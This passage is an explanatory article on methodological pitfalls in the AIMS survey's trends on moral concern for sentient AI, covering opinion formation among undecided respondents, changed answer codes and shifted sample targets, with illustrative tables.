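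Both results can be true, because a person who has grown fond of a robot dog may show it more concern without becoming more willing to agree with general statements about sentient AI. The 2025 version of the paper has a new abstract without the example, but the general claim still appears in Pauketat's summary of the institute's work in 2025, where she writes that moral concern for AI welfare "significantly increased from 2021 to 2023".

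### More opponents without fewer supporters

The reported share can also fall without a single supporter changing their mind. Take an invented group of 100 people, of whom 60 agree that sentient AI deserves respect, 20 disagree and 20 have no opinion:

| What changes | Agree | Disagree | No opinion | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75.0% |
| Five undecided people decide to disagree | 60 | 25 | 15 | 70.6% |
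| Five undecided people decide to agree | 65 | 20 | 15 | 76.5% |
| Five opponents become undecided | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80.0% |
| Five supporters switch to disagreeing | 55 | 25 | 20 | 68.8% |

If reported agreement is 75 percent and five undecided people become opponents, it falls by 4.4 points, even though the same number of people agree. If they become supporters instead, it rises by only 1.5 points, so each new opponent moves the figure about three times as far as each new supporter. The reported share falls if fewer than three in four of the newly decided agree.

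Undecided people forming opinions could explain the whole fall between 2021 and 2023. In 2021, about 62 percent of all respondents agreed and roughly 17 percent had no opinion. If the same share agreed in 2023, but only 12.6 percent had no opinion and all the newly decided disagreed, the reported share, which excludes people with no opinion, would be 71.1 percent. ChatGPT's release between the two waves gave many Americans a reason to form a view about AI for the first time.

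The share with no opinion did fall by that much on another statement, the ban on developing AI sentience, from 16.9 to about 13 percent. Support for the ban rose from 48 to 53 percent of all respondents, while opposition stayed at around 35 percent. People who newly formed an opinion on respect may also have moved to support, in which case some former supporters must have changed their minds. A trend line for all three groups would show whether this happened.

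### Changes in the survey itself

AIMS also asks how many years it will take for AI to become sentient. In 2021, respondents were told to type 0 if they thought it would never happen and −1 if they thought it already had. In 2023, these codes were reversed. Pauketat and colleagues allowed for this when they prepared the data, but they couldn't correct for people who misread the instructions.

Someone who thinks sentient AI is already here would naturally answer 0. In 2021, the researchers put anyone who typed 0 for that reason in the "never" group, which they left out when they calculated the median. In 2023, they counted the same answer as zero years. Suppose seven people guess 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 years, and two others type 0 to mean "now". The median is 10 years under the 2021 codes and 8 under the 2023 codes, though nobody's expectations have changed.

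The reported median fell from 10 years to 5, but the fall was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from the codes. The published figures are also inconsistent. The 2023 report gives those two medians but describes the change as 3 years, while Anthis and colleagues give a median of 5 years for the 2021 data.

The surveys used the same statement about respect in 2021 and 2023, but the population targets for their samples changed. Anthis and colleagues report that the target for people aged 55 or over fell from 45 to 39 percent, and the target for white people fell from 71 to 61 percent. The country can't have changed that much in two years, so the sample providers must have counted people differently. The effect on the respect figure is probably small. If older and younger people differed by 10 points on the statement, the change in the age target would move the overall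 figure by 0.6 points.

### The 2024 wave and after

The clearest trend in AIMS through 2024 is growing support for a ban on developing sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues report that it rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. Neither increase is large, but the total rise of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers advise caution about all such trends, which is sensible because there were only three waves and each surveyed different people.

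The 2024 answers are public, and Pauketat writes that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025. These later samples are the best check on whether support for respect fell after 2021. If agreement stays near 71 percent in both waves, the drop was probably real, while a return to 75 percent would suggest that the 2023 sample included more sceptics by chance. The comparison should also include the share with no opinion.
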